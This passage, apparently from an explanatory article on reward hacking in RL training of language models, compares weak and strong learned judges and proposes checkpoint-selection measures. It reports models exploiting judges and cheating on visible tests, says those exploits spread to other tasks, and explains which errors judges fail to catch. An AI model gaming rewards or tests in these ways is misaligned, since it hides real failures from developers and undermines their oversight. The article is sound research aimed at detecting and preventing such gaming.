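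Every 25 iterations, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the weighted share that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

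On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so a developer who used that reward to choose a checkpoint would have picked a worse one. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Scoring every checkpoint with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and calculated how much less likely the policy would be to produce those responses without it. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

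*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps and checks whether they diverge. A constant bias in either judge can't create or hide a divergence. But if both judges give longer responses higher scores and the policy keeps writing longer ones, both scores will rise and the gap may stay small.

Early stopping is awkward when one policy is trained on both rewards. Chat quality might peak at step 200 while maths keeps improving for another thousand steps, so stopping at the chat peak gives up the later maths gains. DeepSeek adds preference rewards only near the end, which lets training on tool-checked rewards run longer.

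### One policy, two routes

Both rewards train the same parameters, so an exploit learned under one can carry over to tasks scored by the other. DeepSeek's Codeforces result suggests this can happen with exploits of the learned reward, since programming got worse while helpfulness was being optimized.

Exploits also appear to spread beyond the checked tasks where models learn them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat on number puzzles with visible tests also cheated on two other programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to hack its reward led a model to broader misaligned behaviour.

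However, Lambert says that Tülu 3 models learned maths from checked rewards without losing unrelated skills, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that 120 steps of maths training barely changed chat performance. Those models may not have learned any exploit that could spread. None of these studies follows an exploit from a checked route to a preference-scored one within one run. A developer could test for such spread by training only on the checked route and having an outside judge assess chat responses from successive checkpoints.

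### When both rewards fail

Two rewards protect against exploits only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that each accepts 10% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad responses fool both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the figure is

$$0.1\times0.1+0.5\times0.09=5.5\%$$

These are also the rates before training, which then favours exactly the responses that fool both.

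Shared training data is one reason the two rewards can miss the same faults. *SWE-RM* learned from repairs labelled by running tests. If weak tests passed a bad repair, the reward model learned to give similar repairs high scores, so it may miss the same faults as the tests. Updating a reward model with labels from the check would have the same drawback.

Some errors are also hard for a judge to see. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts and contained no tampering. In an exploratory test of two leading models as judges, each was weak at recognizing its own wrong programs that had passed the tests. Zhang also cites a 2025 benchmark, EvilGenie, on which language models detected blatant test-gaming well. A learned score may therefore be better at catching obvious cheating than a plausible bug, especially if the judge and the policy are similar models.

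Using a stronger judge doesn't make its errors independent. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B made about one-seventh as many wrong awards as GPT-4o mini, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Both judges gave credit for satisfying part of a criterion, for claims that the response only implied, and for text on roughly the right topic.

Judges can also agree because they all use the same incomplete instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's when given the training rubric, but preferred the original's without it. The trained model covered more of the points listed in the rubric, but its responses were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An outside judge using the training rubric would have missed this decline.
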